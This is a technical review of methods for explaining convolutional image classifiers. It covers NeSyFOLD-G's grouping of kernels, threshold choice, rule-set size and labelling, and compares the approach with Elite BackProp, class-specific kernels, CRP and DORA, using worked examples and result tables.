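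A better version shuffles images instead of positions. It compares kernel k's map on one of its ten top images with the other kernel's map on a different one of those ten. Each map stays intact, including any preference for the centre, but the two maps are no longer responses to the same image. Rematching all ten images at random and averaging the scores gives one baseline value, and repeating this for many pairs of kernels gives a distribution for setting the threshold.

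The threshold should be strict, because each kernel is compared with 511 others and any of them could exceed it by chance. If 1% of the baseline values exceed the threshold, each group will contain about five unrelated kernels. If 0.1% do, about half the groups will contain an unrelated kernel.

Rematching images can be too strict when the top images all look alike. If a kernel's top ten images all show an airplane in the middle of the sky, two airplane kernels will score high even on mismatched images, and the baseline will count part of their real similarity as chance. Calibration also doesn't help with things that regularly appear side by side, such as cabinets and walls, because their kernels could overlap far more on matching images than on mismatched ones.

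### How researchers choose a threshold

Padalkar and Gupta state a threshold of 0.8 for the rule-sets they print with labels, and they use the same value for bedrooms and desert roads. Their preprint gives no value for the main comparison between grouped and ungrouped kernels, and no results at other thresholds. They mention tuning settings on a validation set of images but do not say whether they tuned the similarity threshold this way. The earlier workshop paper by Padalkar and colleagues mentions the threshold but gives no number. Neither paper shows whether 0.8 is a good choice or how much the results depend on it.

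Other methods use similar thresholds, but on different scales. *VisCUIT* (2022) compares learned vectors for image patches and uses 0.9 to reduce the risk of grouping neurons for different concepts. Describe-and-Dissect, the method in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), uses 0.8 but compares descriptions in words. The similarity expected by chance need not be the same for descriptions as for feature maps, so the 0.8 in Describe-and-Dissect doesn't support the 0.8 in NeSyFOLD-G.

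One alternative is to fix the share of pairs that count as similar. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps*, Krug, Ratul and colleagues (2022) draw a layer as a flat map on which neurons with similar activity are close together. One of their layout methods ranks all pairs by cosine similarity and links the top 7.5%, a figure they describe only as "empirically chosen". Before comparing kernels in a CNN, they average each kernel's feature maps within each class and subtract the average over all classes. This removes the part of a kernel's response that is the same for every class, such as a consistently stronger response at the centre of the frame.

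A percentage threshold adapts to the layer. If all pairs in a layer have the same chance level, raising that level increases their scores without changing their order, so the same pairs stay linked. But a percentage also fixes the number of links in advance, even if no two neurons have anything in common. A layer of 128 neurons has 8,128 pairs, and linking the highest-scoring 7.5% gives about 610 links, or between nine and ten per neuron. If 64 of the neurons were copies of one another, they would form 2,016 identical pairs, and the rule would leave at least two thirds of them unlinked. In a layer of 512 kernels, 7.5% is about 38 links per kernel, which would produce very large groups in a method like NeSyFOLD-G.

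Krug and colleagues compared this layout method with ten others on networks trained to read handwritten digits. They judged the smoothness of the pictures and the size of the coloured regions, and a method that uses no such percentage did best overall. They report no results for percentages other than 7.5%.

A third option is to score the finished groupings and keep the best one. The silhouette method, which *NeurFlow* cites, scores a grouping by how much closer each item is to its own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. This replaces the fixed threshold with a measure of separation, but well-separated clusters may not match concepts that people recognise.

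No published study appears to vary the threshold for grouping kernels and measure how interpretable the groups are. The nearest experiments vary other thresholds. *Concept-Monitor* (2023) varies the score at which a single neuron counts as interpretable. This changed the number of interpretable neurons, which fell to zero at very high thresholds, but later layers were more interpretable at every threshold that left any neurons to compare. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) varies the activation level at which a neuron counts as active. Across 100 randomly chosen neurons, lowering that level made some categories of label more common and others rarer. Neither result applies directly to groups, but the second suggests that a threshold can change what an explanation means as well as how long it is.

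Such a study would also have to treat layers separately. *Conceptual Content in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) compares neurons by the correlation between their responses to different classes and finds that the average correlation falls in higher layers. Since correlation already accounts for the chance level, this suggests that kernels in higher layers really are more distinct, and that the same threshold would give smaller groups in those layers.

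The similarities between kernels do not depend on the threshold, so one can compute them once and then do little more than rerun FOLD-SE-M for each new value. The main expense would be paying people to judge whether the groups at each threshold make sense.

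## What grouping did to NeSyFOLD's rules

Padalkar and Gupta claim that grouping kernels shortens the extracted rules and therefore makes them easier to understand. Their experiments mostly show that the rules do get shorter, but the claim that they are easier to understand relies on a study in which people read a rather different kind of rule.

### How FOLD-SE-M learns a rule

FOLD-SE-M produces each rule as a default with exceptions. The standard example is that birds fly unless they are penguins. In NeSyFOLD-G, each rule's conclusion is an image class, and its conditions test whether particular kernel groups are active or inactive.

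To learn a rule for bedrooms, the algorithm treats bedroom images as positive examples and all other images as negative ones. It adds conditions one at a time, choosing those that keep the positives and exclude the negatives. A setting called the ratio limits how many negatives the default may cover for each positive. The algorithm then swaps positives and negatives and runs again to learn which conditions pick out the images the default misclassified. Those conditions become the exception, which can have exceptions of its own. A second setting, the tail, is the minimum number of training images a rule must cover. Padalkar and colleagues note in their workshop paper that raising the tail generally gives fewer rules.

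Suppose there are 100 bedrooms and 100 bathrooms, and a "bed" group is active on 90 of the bedrooms and 20 of the bathrooms. The default "bedroom if bed" lets through 20 negatives for 90 positives, a ratio of 0.22, which is well within the limit of 0.8 that Padalkar and Gupta used for their printed rule-sets. Among those 110 images, a "bathtub" group is active on 15 of the bathrooms and 3 of the bedrooms. FOLD-SE-M could then produce two rules:

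- An image is a bedroom if "bed" is active, unless exception 1 applies.
- Exception 1 applies if "bathtub" is active.

Together they cover 87 bedrooms and 5 bathrooms. The size of this rule-set is 3, because Padalkar and Gupta count every condition in the body of every rule, including references to exceptions. They don't say in the workshop paper that they count these references, but the sizes they give there for two printed rule-sets, 19 and 16, are correct only if the references are included.

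### Replacing the end of the network

A standard VGG-16 passes the output of its last convolutional layer to fully connected layers, which compute a score for each class. Padalkar and Gupta replace everything after the last convolutional layer with the rules. For a new image, they compute each group's 0 or 1 as in training, then check the rules from top to bottom and take the class from the first rule whose conditions hold. They can also run the rules through s(CASP), a logic-program interpreter that prints the conditions behind each answer.

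The rules form an ordered list, so a reader cannot interpret a lower rule on its own. FOLD-SE-M puts the rules that cover the most images first and the rules for outliers last. In one ungrouped rule-set from the workshop paper, the sixth rule classifies an image as a forest road because a kernel labelled "road2" is inactive. This makes sense only for the few images that none of the first five rules matched.

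This replacement lowers accuracy. On five kinds of room, the full network classifies 85% of test images correctly, while the ungrouped rules classify 64% correctly. On 43 classes of traffic sign, the figures are 98% and 75%. Padalkar and Gupta attribute the loss to converting kernel responses to zeros and ones, which discards how strongly each kernel responds. They expect the loss to grow with the number of classes because more classes mean more kernels to convert.

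ERIC, the earlier system, had the same problem. Townsend and colleagues extracted its rules with a decision-tree algorithm and saw accuracy fall by an average of 10% in the best case. NeSyFOLD's rules were shorter than ERIC's even before grouping. On the traffic signs, Padalkar and colleagues report an average size of 418 for NeSyFOLD and 626 for ERIC, with accuracies of 75% and 73%.

### Grouped and ungrouped rules compared

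Padalkar and Gupta compared rules learned from groups with rules learned from single kernels. They started with a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained it further for 100 epochs (passes through the training images) on each of eight datasets. Six are subsets of Places, a collection of scene photographs. The other two are the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The table shows averages over five runs, with the ungrouped result first in each cell.

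| Dataset | Size of rule-set | Distinct kernels or groups | Rules | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 28 → 11 | 16 → 8 | 12 → 7 | 0.92 → 0.93 | 0.93 → 0.93 |
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 49 → 31 | 28 → 20 | 21 → 15 | 0.84 → 0.86 | 0.85 → 0.87 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 26 → 18 | 16 → 12 | 13 → 10 | 0.92 → 0.92 | 0.94 → 0.94 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 60 → 53 | 32 → 30 | 23 → 21 | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.83 → 0.83 |
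| Five kinds of room | 131 → 83 | 56 → 41 | 52 → 34 | 0.64 → 0.65 | 0.67 → 0.68 |
| Ten kinds of room | 78 → 184 | 33 → 74 | 32 → 73 | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.23 → 0.33 |
| GTSRB, 43 signs | 418 → 320 | 206 → 176 | 134 → 98 | 0.75 → 0.76 | 0.75 → 0.76 |
| MNIST, 10 digits | 271 → 216 | 132 → 103 | 90 → 79 | 0.91 → 0.90 | 0.91 → 0.90 |

Excluding the ten kinds of room, grouping shortened the rules on every dataset, by 31% on average, while accuracy and fidelity stayed within two percentage points. The reduction ranged from 61% for bathrooms and bedrooms to 12% for desert roads, driveways and highways. The 12% reduction, from 60 ± 11 to 53 ± 6, could be due to chance. If the ± values are standard deviations over five runs, the difference of 7 has a standard error of about 5.6, while the 61% reduction, from 28 ± 5 to 11 ± 2, is about seven times its standard error.

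Most of the reduction came from having fewer rules, and the length of the rules hardly changed. On five kinds of room, grouping cut the number of rules by a third, but the average rule still had about two and a half conditions. On the traffic signs, the average rule grew slightly, from 3.1 conditions to 3.3.

Redundant kernels probably explain much of this. In an appendix, Padalkar and colleagues give an ungrouped rule-set for telling bathrooms from bedrooms. It uses ten kernels, seven of them labelled "bed". Evidently no single bed kernel was reliable enough, so FOLD-SE-M kept adding rules to catch the beds that earlier rules missed. Averaging several bed kernels should give a steadier signal, and Padalkar and Gupta also argue that groups make better features.

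The comparison leaves some doubt about how much of the reduction is due to grouping. Padalkar and Gupta don't list the ratio and tail used for the figures in the table. If they tuned these separately for grouped and ungrouped rules, a higher tail for the grouped rules could account for part of the difference. They also don't report how many kernels the groups contain. Eight groups of five kernels would involve 40 kernels, more than the 16 in the ungrouped rules, so inspecting every kernel behind the rules could take more work after grouping.

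### The exception with ten classes

In Padalkar and Gupta's results for ten kinds of room, grouping more than doubled the average size of the rule-set, from 78 to 184. This contradicts the claim in their conclusion that NeSyFOLD-G "always generates a smaller rule-set".

They attribute the increase to failed runs. FOLD-SE-M found no usable rules in two of the five ungrouped runs and one of the five grouped runs. If a failed run counts as a rule-set of size zero, the extra failure makes the ungrouped average misleadingly small.

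The reported standard deviations suggest that the averages include failed runs as zeros. With two of the five runs counted as zero, an average of 78 means the other three averaged 130. If those three were all exactly 130, the standard deviation would be 64, close to the reported 66. For the grouped rules, with one run counted as zero, an average of 184 means the other four averaged 230. If those four were equal, the standard deviation would be 92, close to the reported 97. The accuracy and fidelity figures fit the same pattern.

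| Ten kinds of room | Single kernels | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that produced rules | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Average size, all runs | 78 | 184 |
| Implied average size, successful runs | 130 | 230 |
| Average accuracy, all runs | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Implied average accuracy, successful runs | 0.33 | 0.38 |

The failed runs explain only part of the increase, because the grouped rule-sets were still about 77% larger when both methods found rules. In those runs, the gain in accuracy also shrinks from ten percentage points to about four. Padalkar and Gupta suggest that better features let FOLD-SE-M find more rules and so reach a higher accuracy. If so, better features can lengthen an explanation as well as shorten it. With two classes, the ungrouped rules were already accurate, so grouping could only make them more compact, but with ten classes the ungrouped rules left much unexplained.

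Neither version explains the ten-class network well, since the network is right 70% of the time. In separate work on ungrouped rules, Padalkar and colleagues learned the rules only from the 10% of images in each class that the network classified most confidently. This raised accuracy more than grouping had, to 0.42, and used far fewer conditions, with an average size of 131. They did not try this method with grouped kernels.

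### How a group gets its label

FOLD-SE-M's rules refer to groups by number. To replace the numbers with words, Padalkar and Gupta use ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined every object and named it. The outlines are called masks. The procedure has five steps:

1. Find the ADE20K images with the highest group norms.
2. Enlarge each member kernel's feature map to the size of the photograph, and keep only the pixels where the kernel is active.
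3. For each named object, compute the share of those active pixels that fall inside its mask.
4. Average the shares over the images for each kernel, and then over the kernels in the group.
5. Label the group with the highest-scoring object and any others whose scores are within a set margin of it.

If a group scores 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers, a margin of 0.1 gives the label "cabinets1_door1". With the margin of 0.05 that Padalkar and Gupta used for their printed rules, the label is just "cabinets1".

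Padalkar and Gupta call the score in step 3 IoU, but it isn't intersection over union. Writing $K$ for the kernel's active pixels and $C$ for the pixels inside the object's mask, the two formulas are

$$\text{their score}=\frac{|K\cap C|}{|K|},\qquad \text{IoU}=\frac{|K\cap C|}{|K\cup C|}$$

Their score does not penalise an object for extending far beyond the kernel's active region, which favours large things such as walls, floors and buildings. For example, a kernel that detects towel racks might have an active region of 2,500 pixels, of which 1,000 cover the whole rack and 1,500 fall on the wall around it. The visible wall has 20,000 pixels. Their score is 0.6 for the wall and 0.4 for the rack, so the kernel is labelled "wall". True IoU is 0.07 for the wall and 0.4 for the rack, so it would correctly label the kernel "rack".

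This situation is probably common for small objects, because the feature map is so coarse that the enlarged response usually spills onto whatever is behind them. The formula also counts every active pixel equally, however weak the response, so a kernel that responds strongly to a tap and weakly across the rest of the frame would score mostly on the background.

The labels "wall1" and "wall3" in the bathroom rules may be cases of this. Padalkar and Gupta suspect that these groups detect tiles, and they attribute the labels to the masks, which mark those pixels only as "wall". If the groups do detect tiles, more specific mask labels would help. But if they detect something small that hangs on bathroom walls, the problem is in the score, and new mask labels would not fix it.

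Labels for single kernels have been less accurate. In the appendix by Padalkar and colleagues, an ungrouped rule-set for desert roads, forest roads and streets uses 18 kernels, 15 of them labelled "building". The first rule for forest roads requires "building9" to be active, but the network probably does not recognise forests by buildings. The grouped rules for the same three classes are more sensible, since they identify streets by "building" and forest roads by "tree", with exceptions. Grouping may have improved the labels by averaging out the errors of individual kernels, but one pair of rule-sets is weak evidence for this.

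Padalkar and Gupta found the label "cabinet4_wall5" hard to interpret. It could mean that the group mixes cabinet kernels with wall kernels, or that its kernels respond to regions containing both objects. Their procedure computes scores for each kernel that would help distinguish these cases, but step 4 averages them across the group. Suppose a group has two kernels. If one scores 1.0 for cabinets and the other 1.0 for walls, the group scores 0.5 for each object. If both kernels respond along the edge where cabinet meets wall, each scores 0.5 for both objects, and the group's scores are the same. Printing each kernel's scores would separate these two cases, but identifying a kernel that responds to cabinets in some images and walls in others would require its scores for each image.

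Single kernels can have double labels, so a double label does not show that grouping has mixed two concepts. The ungrouped rules for bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens include "cabinet1_wall1", "cabinet6_wall12" and "cabinet9_wall13", each of which stands for one kernel.

### Are shorter rules easier to understand?

Padalkar and Gupta treat the reduction in size as "a direct indication" of better interpretability, citing experiments by Isaac Lage and colleagues. Others have kept this assumption. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a rule-set's size as a key factor in whether people can understand it.

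Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, gave people rules about which food and medicine suited imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to make a recommendation, check one, or decide whether a change in the alien's circumstances would affect one. The researchers varied the number and length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts, and how often terms recurred, and measured speed, accuracy and how hard people found each explanation to use. As in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, new concepts mattered more than repeated terms, and this held on all three tasks and for both food and medicine.

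That finding supports grouping in one respect. Rule-set size counts a condition each time it recurs, but the number of distinct conditions matters more if new concepts are the main burden on a reader. Grouping reduced both counts on every dataset except the ten kinds of room. However, a smaller rule set can use more kernels. For bathrooms and bedrooms, ungrouped NeSyFOLD's rules have an average size of 28 and use 16 kernels, while ERIC's have an average size of 52 but give the reader only 11 kernels to learn.

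A more important difference from NeSyFOLD-G is that participants in Lage and colleagues' experiments knew what every term meant. The researchers wrote the rules by hand and gave participants a dictionary of exactly what each category contained, so only the form of the explanation varied. Grouping shortens the rules but also changes what their terms mean. Replacing three single kernels with a group called "cabinet4_wall5" removes two conditions, but that doesn't help a reader who cannot tell what the group detects. Lage and colleagues also cite studies in which larger models were easier to interpret, and one in which intermediate concepts sometimes helped people work faster if they could recognise the concepts.

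The rules also differ in structure. Lage and colleagues chose a format that lets a reader scan for the one rule that applies, while a reader of NeSyFOLD's rules has to rule out every earlier rule first and follow the exceptions. The ungrouped rule-set for five kinds of room has 50 separate definitions for its exceptions, many of which refer to one another. A raw count of conditions doesn't reflect such differences, and it can include rules that have no effect. In the appendix's bathroom and bedroom rules, the fourth rule classifies an image as a bathroom if "bed3" is inactive, so the fifth, which classifies it as a bedroom under the same condition, can never apply.

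How much the size of a rule-set matters also depends on what the reader wants to do. Padalkar and colleagues point out that a large rule-set is less of a problem for an expert checking one prediction, who can read the justification from s(CASP). Going from 28 conditions to 11 could make a real difference to someone who wants to understand the whole classifier, but going from 418 to 320 on the traffic signs probably would not, since few people would study either list in full.

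Nobody appears to have asked people whether the kernels in NeSyFOLD-G's groups share a concept. Padalkar and Gupta say that the labelled rules "make intuitive sense to humans", but report no test of this. The nearest evidence concerns single kernels. Padalkar and colleagues took test images that the rules had classified correctly and checked by eye whether the region where each relevant kernel was active showed a concept from its label. One visible concept was enough for a pass, however many the label contained. The pass rate rose as they widened the margin, which is unsurprising because a wider margin puts more words in each label, and a longer label is more likely to include something visible in the region.

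In the workshop paper, Padalkar and colleagues trained a network on deserts, highways and lakes, then used the kernel labels to write their own rule that an image is a beach if the "sand" and "water" kernels are both active. The rule correctly classified 690 of 1,000 beach photographs, although the network had never trained on beaches. This is better evidence that the labels are meaningful, because it does not depend on anyone's judgement of a picture. But they tested the rule only on beaches, so the result does not show how many deserts or lakes it would also classify as beaches. Repeating the experiment with groups, and with other scenes included, would take little work and would test whether grouping makes the labels more reliable.

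### Training the kernels instead

Grouping deals with redundant kernels after training, but a network can also be trained to have fewer of them. Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi (2021) do this in *Elite BackProp* by giving each class a small set of "elite" kernels and discouraging the rest from responding to that class. They argue that a network should need only one kernel for trees, shared by every class with trees in it.

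During training, Elite BackProp keeps a running total $D_{j,c}$ of kernel $j$'s average activation on images of class $c$. The $K$ kernels with the highest totals are the elite for that class. The method then adds a penalty to the network's usual training objective:

$$R=\sum_i\sum_j w_{j,c_i}\,A_{i,j},\qquad w_{j,c}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } j \text{ is elite for } c\\[2pt] D_{j,c}/D_{K,c} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

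Here $A_{i,j}$ is kernel $j$'s average activation on image $i$, $c_i$ is the image's class, and $D_{K,c}$ is the total of the lowest-ranked elite kernel. The weight is largest for kernels ranked just below the elite ones, so the penalty is strongest for the kernels most likely to duplicate an elite kernel.

On a three-class set of road scenes, ordinary training gave a decision tree that used 44 kernels and matched the network's predictions on 82% of images. After Elite BackProp, the tree used 12 kernels and matched them on 90%. The network's accuracy was also slightly higher, at 89.5% compared with 87.5%.

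Padalkar and colleagues combined Elite BackProp with ungrouped NeSyFOLD, using 5 elite kernels per class on the smaller datasets and 20 on the two largest. Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) extended this idea in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*. They assign a few kernels to each class before training, then train them to be on for images of that class and off for all others. For each kernel, they subtract a cutoff from the norm and pass the result through a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The training objective pushes these values towards their target of 1 or 0. Rounding them afterwards therefore loses little information, whereas NeSyFOLD-G has to impose zeros and ones on kernels that weren't trained to produce them.

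The table compares rule-set sizes, with accuracy in brackets. The last column gives results for the best of the 2025 paper's five training strategies, which assigns kernels to classes at random.

| Dataset | Single kernels | Groups | Elite BackProp | Class-specific kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 28 (92%) | 11 (93%) | 12 (92%) | 5 (98%) |
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 49 (84%) | 31 (86%) | 16 (86%) | 7 (95%) |
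| Desert road, forest road, street | 26 (92%) | 18 (92%) | 7 (91%) | 7 (97%) |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 60 (79%) | 53 (80%) | 23 (78%) | 18 (89%) |
| Five kinds of room | 131 (64%) | 83 (65%) | 30 (67%) | 8 (75%) |
| Ten kinds of room | 78 (20%) | 184 (30%) | 65 (44%) | 29 (61%) |
| GTSRB | 418 (75%) | 320 (76%) | 99 (85%) | 43 (95%) |

Grouping matches Elite BackProp only on bathrooms and bedrooms. On the other datasets, Elite BackProp's rules are less than 60% as long as grouping's, with similar or better accuracy. For ten kinds of room, Elite BackProp's rules also had the advantage of coming from the most confident 10% of images. Averaged over the seven datasets, rules from class-specific kernels are 53% shorter than Elite BackProp's and nine percentage points more accurate, and their accuracy is within three points of the network's.

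One clear disadvantage of these methods is that they explain a different network from the original. A hospital that wants to know how its existing classifier works would learn little from the rules of a retrained one, even if the two were equally accurate. Grouping leaves the weights unchanged, so it can explain a network already in use. Padalkar's group has nevertheless moved towards training. In *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, Padalkar and Gupta (2025) extend rule extraction to vision transformers, image models without kernels that detect separate concepts. They add a layer and train its neurons to act as sparse on-off concept detectors for FOLD-SE-M.

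The 2025 results on class-specific kernels also show that a rule-set can be short and accurate without explaining the network's classifications. In one strategy, Padalkar and colleagues trained the network only to switch the assigned kernels on and off, not to classify. The rules averaged 14 conditions and 79% accuracy, compared with 36 conditions and 78% for Elite BackProp. The network itself classified only 26% of images correctly, and the rules matched its classifications on 24% of images.

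Class-specific training may also make the rules less informative. A kernel trained to respond to every bathroom and nothing else is close to being a bathroom detector, so a reader learns little from the rule "bathroom if kernel 145 is active" beyond the fact that the network recognises bathrooms. Padalkar and colleagues looked at the top three images for each class's leading kernel and found that the bathroom kernels respond to toilets and sinks, so the kernels keep some connection to objects. But a reader might learn more from a longer rule that tests for toilets and sinks separately. Elite BackProp avoids some of this problem because several classes can share an elite kernel. In Kasioumis and colleagues' road scenes, kernels for trees and buildings appear in the rules for more than one class.

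## CRP and DORA: comparing kernels on each other's top images

NeSyFOLD-G compares two kernels on the top images of only one of them, so kernel E can belong to kernel D's group while D is missing from E's. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) and DORA use the top images of both kernels and give each pair one score. CRP compares whole feature maps, as NeSyFOLD-G does. DORA reduces each map to one number per image, so it measures whether two kernels respond to the same images, regardless of where in each image they respond.

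### Averaging both directions

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, first posted in 2022, begin with the same calculation as NeSyFOLD-G. Let $c_{q,p}$ be the average cosine similarity between the maps of kernels $q$ and $p$ on $q$'s $k$ top images. They repeat the calculation on $p$'s top images and take the mean of the two results:

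$$\rho_{q,p}=\frac{c_{q,p}+c_{p,q}}{2}$$

In their experiments $k$ is 40, which they call an arbitrary choice. They already had 40 top images for every kernel.

In the earlier example, E scored 1 on D's top images and D scored 0.5 on E's, so $\rho$ is 0.75. At a threshold of 0.8, the symmetric score would keep the two kernels apart, whereas NeSyFOLD-G puts E in D's group. The average also hides the difference between the two scores, which may mean that D is a specific kernel and E a more general one. A pair that scores 0.75 in both directions gets the same $\rho$, so detecting such cases requires both scores.

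Achtibat and colleagues turn each similarity into a distance, $d=1-\rho$, and pass the distances to t-SNE, an algorithm that arranges items on a flat map, keeping each one near its closest neighbours where possible. A person then looks for clusters on the map. This avoids having to justify a similarity threshold such as 0.8, but two people may draw cluster boundaries differently. Achtibat and colleagues also acknowledge that t-SNE may distort which items are neighbours.

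### Clusters in VGG-16

CRP is mainly meant to measure how much each kernel contributed to a particular classification. This contribution, called the kernel's relevance, is positive if the kernel supported the class and negative if it counted against the class. Achtibat and colleagues use relevance to check whether kernels that are close together on the map have the same function.

They mapped the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. One cluster contains the four filters for buttons and keys. All four respond in similar places on pictures of laptops and remote controls, but they are not duplicates, because their relevance to each class differs. Filters 7 and 94, which respond to round buttons, support "remote control" and count against "laptop". Filter 357, which responds to keyboard layouts, does the opposite. Filter 446 has little relevance to either class but is highly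 relevant to "typewriter keyboard". The four filters therefore help the network tell similar objects apart. A group norm that averaged all four would indicate that an image contains buttons but not which kind.

A second cluster contains four filters for the legs of dogs and other animals. Based on the filters' top images, Achtibat and colleagues describe two as responding to light fur and two to dark fur, with one filter in each pair responding to long hair and the other to short hair. These descriptions only loosely match how the network uses the filters. For a brown, long-haired dog, the two most relevant filters were the ones described as responding to short hair.

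Two other clusters form chains. One runs from filters for waves, through turquoise water and underwater corals, to a filter for grass and sand. The other runs from cat faces through flat-faced cats and pugs, animals with dark eyes, and dots on plain round shapes to objects of almost uniform colour. Neighbouring filters in each chain are similar, but those at the two ends have no concept in common. Single linkage could merge such a chain into one group, and a person reading the map has to decide where to divide it.

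The researchers selected and described these example clusters themselves. They don't report how many clusters on the map are coherent, and they didn't ask anyone else to interpret them. Their user study, with 25 people for each explanation method, tested whether explanations helped people notice that a classifier was relying on a black border around the image. People who saw CRP's explanations were right 80.9% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the next best method, but those explanations presented kernels one at a time, so the study did not test the clusters.

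Ranking kernels by relevance may save more work than grouping them when the goal is to understand a single classification. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, an average of 58 of the 512 kernels accounted for 85% of the relevance in favour of the network's answer. Switching off the 14 most relevant kernels cut the network's confidence in that answer by 85%. Achtibat and colleagues suggest that grouping could reduce the work further.

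### Choosing top images by relevance

Relevance is another criterion for choosing a kernel's top images. Achtibat and colleagues calculate it by passing the network's score for a class backwards through the layers. If a neuron sums the products $a_i w_i$ of its inputs and weights to get $z$, input $i$ receives the fraction $a_i w_i/z$ of that neuron's relevance. A kernel's relevance on an image is the sum of the relevance at all positions in its map.

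Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the activations of two kernels. On one image they are 5 and 6, so the neuron outputs zero and neither kernel receives any relevance through it. On another image they are 3 and 1, so the neuron outputs 2, and the first kernel receives 3/2 of the neuron's relevance and the second −1/2. For the first kernel, the first image ranks higher by activation but the second ranks higher by relevance.

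The two rankings often disagree. In VGG-16, their sets of top images overlap by less than 0.3 on average. Some of the disagreement in early layers is harmless, because thousands of images may contain a feature such as red stripes, and two rankings are unlikely to put the same few at the top.

Some kernels seem to change their meaning entirely when their top images are chosen by relevance instead of activation. Filter 350 in VGG-16's second-to-last convolutional layer activates most strongly for brightly coloured cars and for fruit and vegetables with a coarse texture, but the classes for which it is most relevant are "alligator", "limousine" and "crocodile". It was the second most relevant filter in its layer for the top alligator image, but only the 27th for the top ambulance image, where it accounted for 0.8% of the relevance. Apparently the network uses the texture mainly to recognise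 reptiles, even though artichokes and bananas activate the filter more strongly.

Changing the top images can also change a kernel's neighbours, even though $\rho$ still compares activations. Filters 38 and 55, in the first layer of a network that identifies birds, both respond most strongly to green. Filter 55 also responds to yellow, and its most relevant images are yellow. Suppose their activation maps have a similarity of 0.9 on green images and 0.1 on yellow ones. Choosing the top images by activation gives green images for both filters, so $\rho$ is 0.9. Choosing them by relevance gives green images for filter 38 and yellow ones for filter 55, so $\rho$ falls to 0.5.

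Relevance also has the advantage of depending less on how a map is reduced to a single number. The top images for filter 323 in VGG-16's last convolutional layer show the sea when ranked by the sum of its activations, but mostly the legs of long-haired dogs when ranked by the maximum. With relevance, both the sum and the maximum select images of the sea. For filter 126 in the layer before it, the maximum activation selects bow ties and neck ties, while the sum selects round, orange objects. Both relevance rankings select ties.

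However, selecting the images on which a kernel's relevance is highest leaves out those on which the kernel counts against a class. Filter 357 is useful partly because it is evidence against "remote control", yet pictures of remote controls are unlikely to be among its most relevant images. Relevance scores also depend on the class being examined and on the rules for passing relevance backwards, which may need adjusting for each type of network. Achtibat and colleagues suggest looking at both the most relevant and the most activating images.

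### DORA's distance

*DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) compares units by their average activations on each other's top images. A unit can be a kernel or one of the network's outputs, which gives the score for a class. For a kernel, *DORA* reduces the activation map to its mean or maximum. It calls this measure of difference between units the Extreme-Activation distance.

DORA splits the dataset into $n$ blocks of $d$ images and, for each unit, keeps the image from each block that activates it most strongly. For example, 50,000 images in blocks of 500 give each unit 100 top images. DORA uses blocks because the image with the strongest response in the whole dataset can be unrepresentative. For the "Siberian husky" output of a ResNet18, the strongest image in ImageNet's validation set shows several dogs and belongs to the class "dogsled".

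Dividing 1,000 images at random into ten blocks and taking the strongest from each usually keeps only six or seven of the overall top ten, because the others share a block with a stronger image. Weaker images from the remaining blocks take their places. Larger blocks give more extreme images, so the block size $d$ controls how far the comparison concentrates on a unit's strongest responses.

Let $\mu_j^i$ be unit $j$'s average activation on unit $i$'s top images. Each pair of units then has two vectors, one for each set of images, and the distance depends on the angle between them:

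$$r_{ij}=\left(\mu_i^i,\ \mu_j^i\right),\qquad r_{ji}=\left(\mu_i^j,\ \mu_j^j\right),\qquad d_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{1-\cos\left(r_{ij},r_{ji}\right)}$$

Suppose A averages 8 and B averages 2 on A's top images, while A averages 2 and B averages 8 on B's top images. The vectors are (8, 2) for A and (2, 8) for B. Their dot product is 16 + 16 = 32 and the product of their lengths is 68, so the cosine is 0.47 and the distance is √0.53/√2 = 0.51. The table compares this pair with four others.

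| A and B on A's images | A and B on B's images | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 8) | (8, 8) | 1 | 0 |
| (8, 8) | (2, 8) | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| (8, 2) | (2, 8) | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| (8, 0) | (0, 8) | 0 | 0.71 |
| (8, −1) | (−1, 8) | −0.25 | 0.79 |

The second row could show a striped-pillow kernel, A, and a general pillow kernel, B. B responds fully to A's top images, while A responds only weakly to B's.

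Negative values are possible because Bykov and colleagues first standardise each unit's activations to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the dataset. A unit unrelated to A's images therefore averages about 0 on them, and two unrelated units have a distance of about 0.71 in any layer. The chance level of CRP's similarity, by contrast, varies from layer to layer.

Standardising also stops strong units from dominating. If every activation of B in the third row were ten times as large, the vectors would be (8, 20) and (2, 80). The distance would fall from 0.51 to 0.18, although neither unit's preferences had changed.

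A layer-wise version of the distance uses longer vectors, which contain the average activation of every unit in the layer. Two units are close if their top images produce similar average activations across the layer. In the example below, a layer has four units, and A and B respond to each other's images as before.

| Average activation of A, B, C and D | On A's images | On B's images | Layer-wise distance |
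|---|---|---|---|
| C responds to both sets | (8, 2, 6, 0) | (2, 8, 6, 0) | 0.42 |
| C responds to A's images, D to B's | (8, 2, 6, 0) | (2, 8, 0, 6) | 0.59 |

The pairwise distance is 0.51 in both rows. The layer-wise distance is smaller when a third unit responds similarly to both sets of images, which is further evidence that the sets have something in common.

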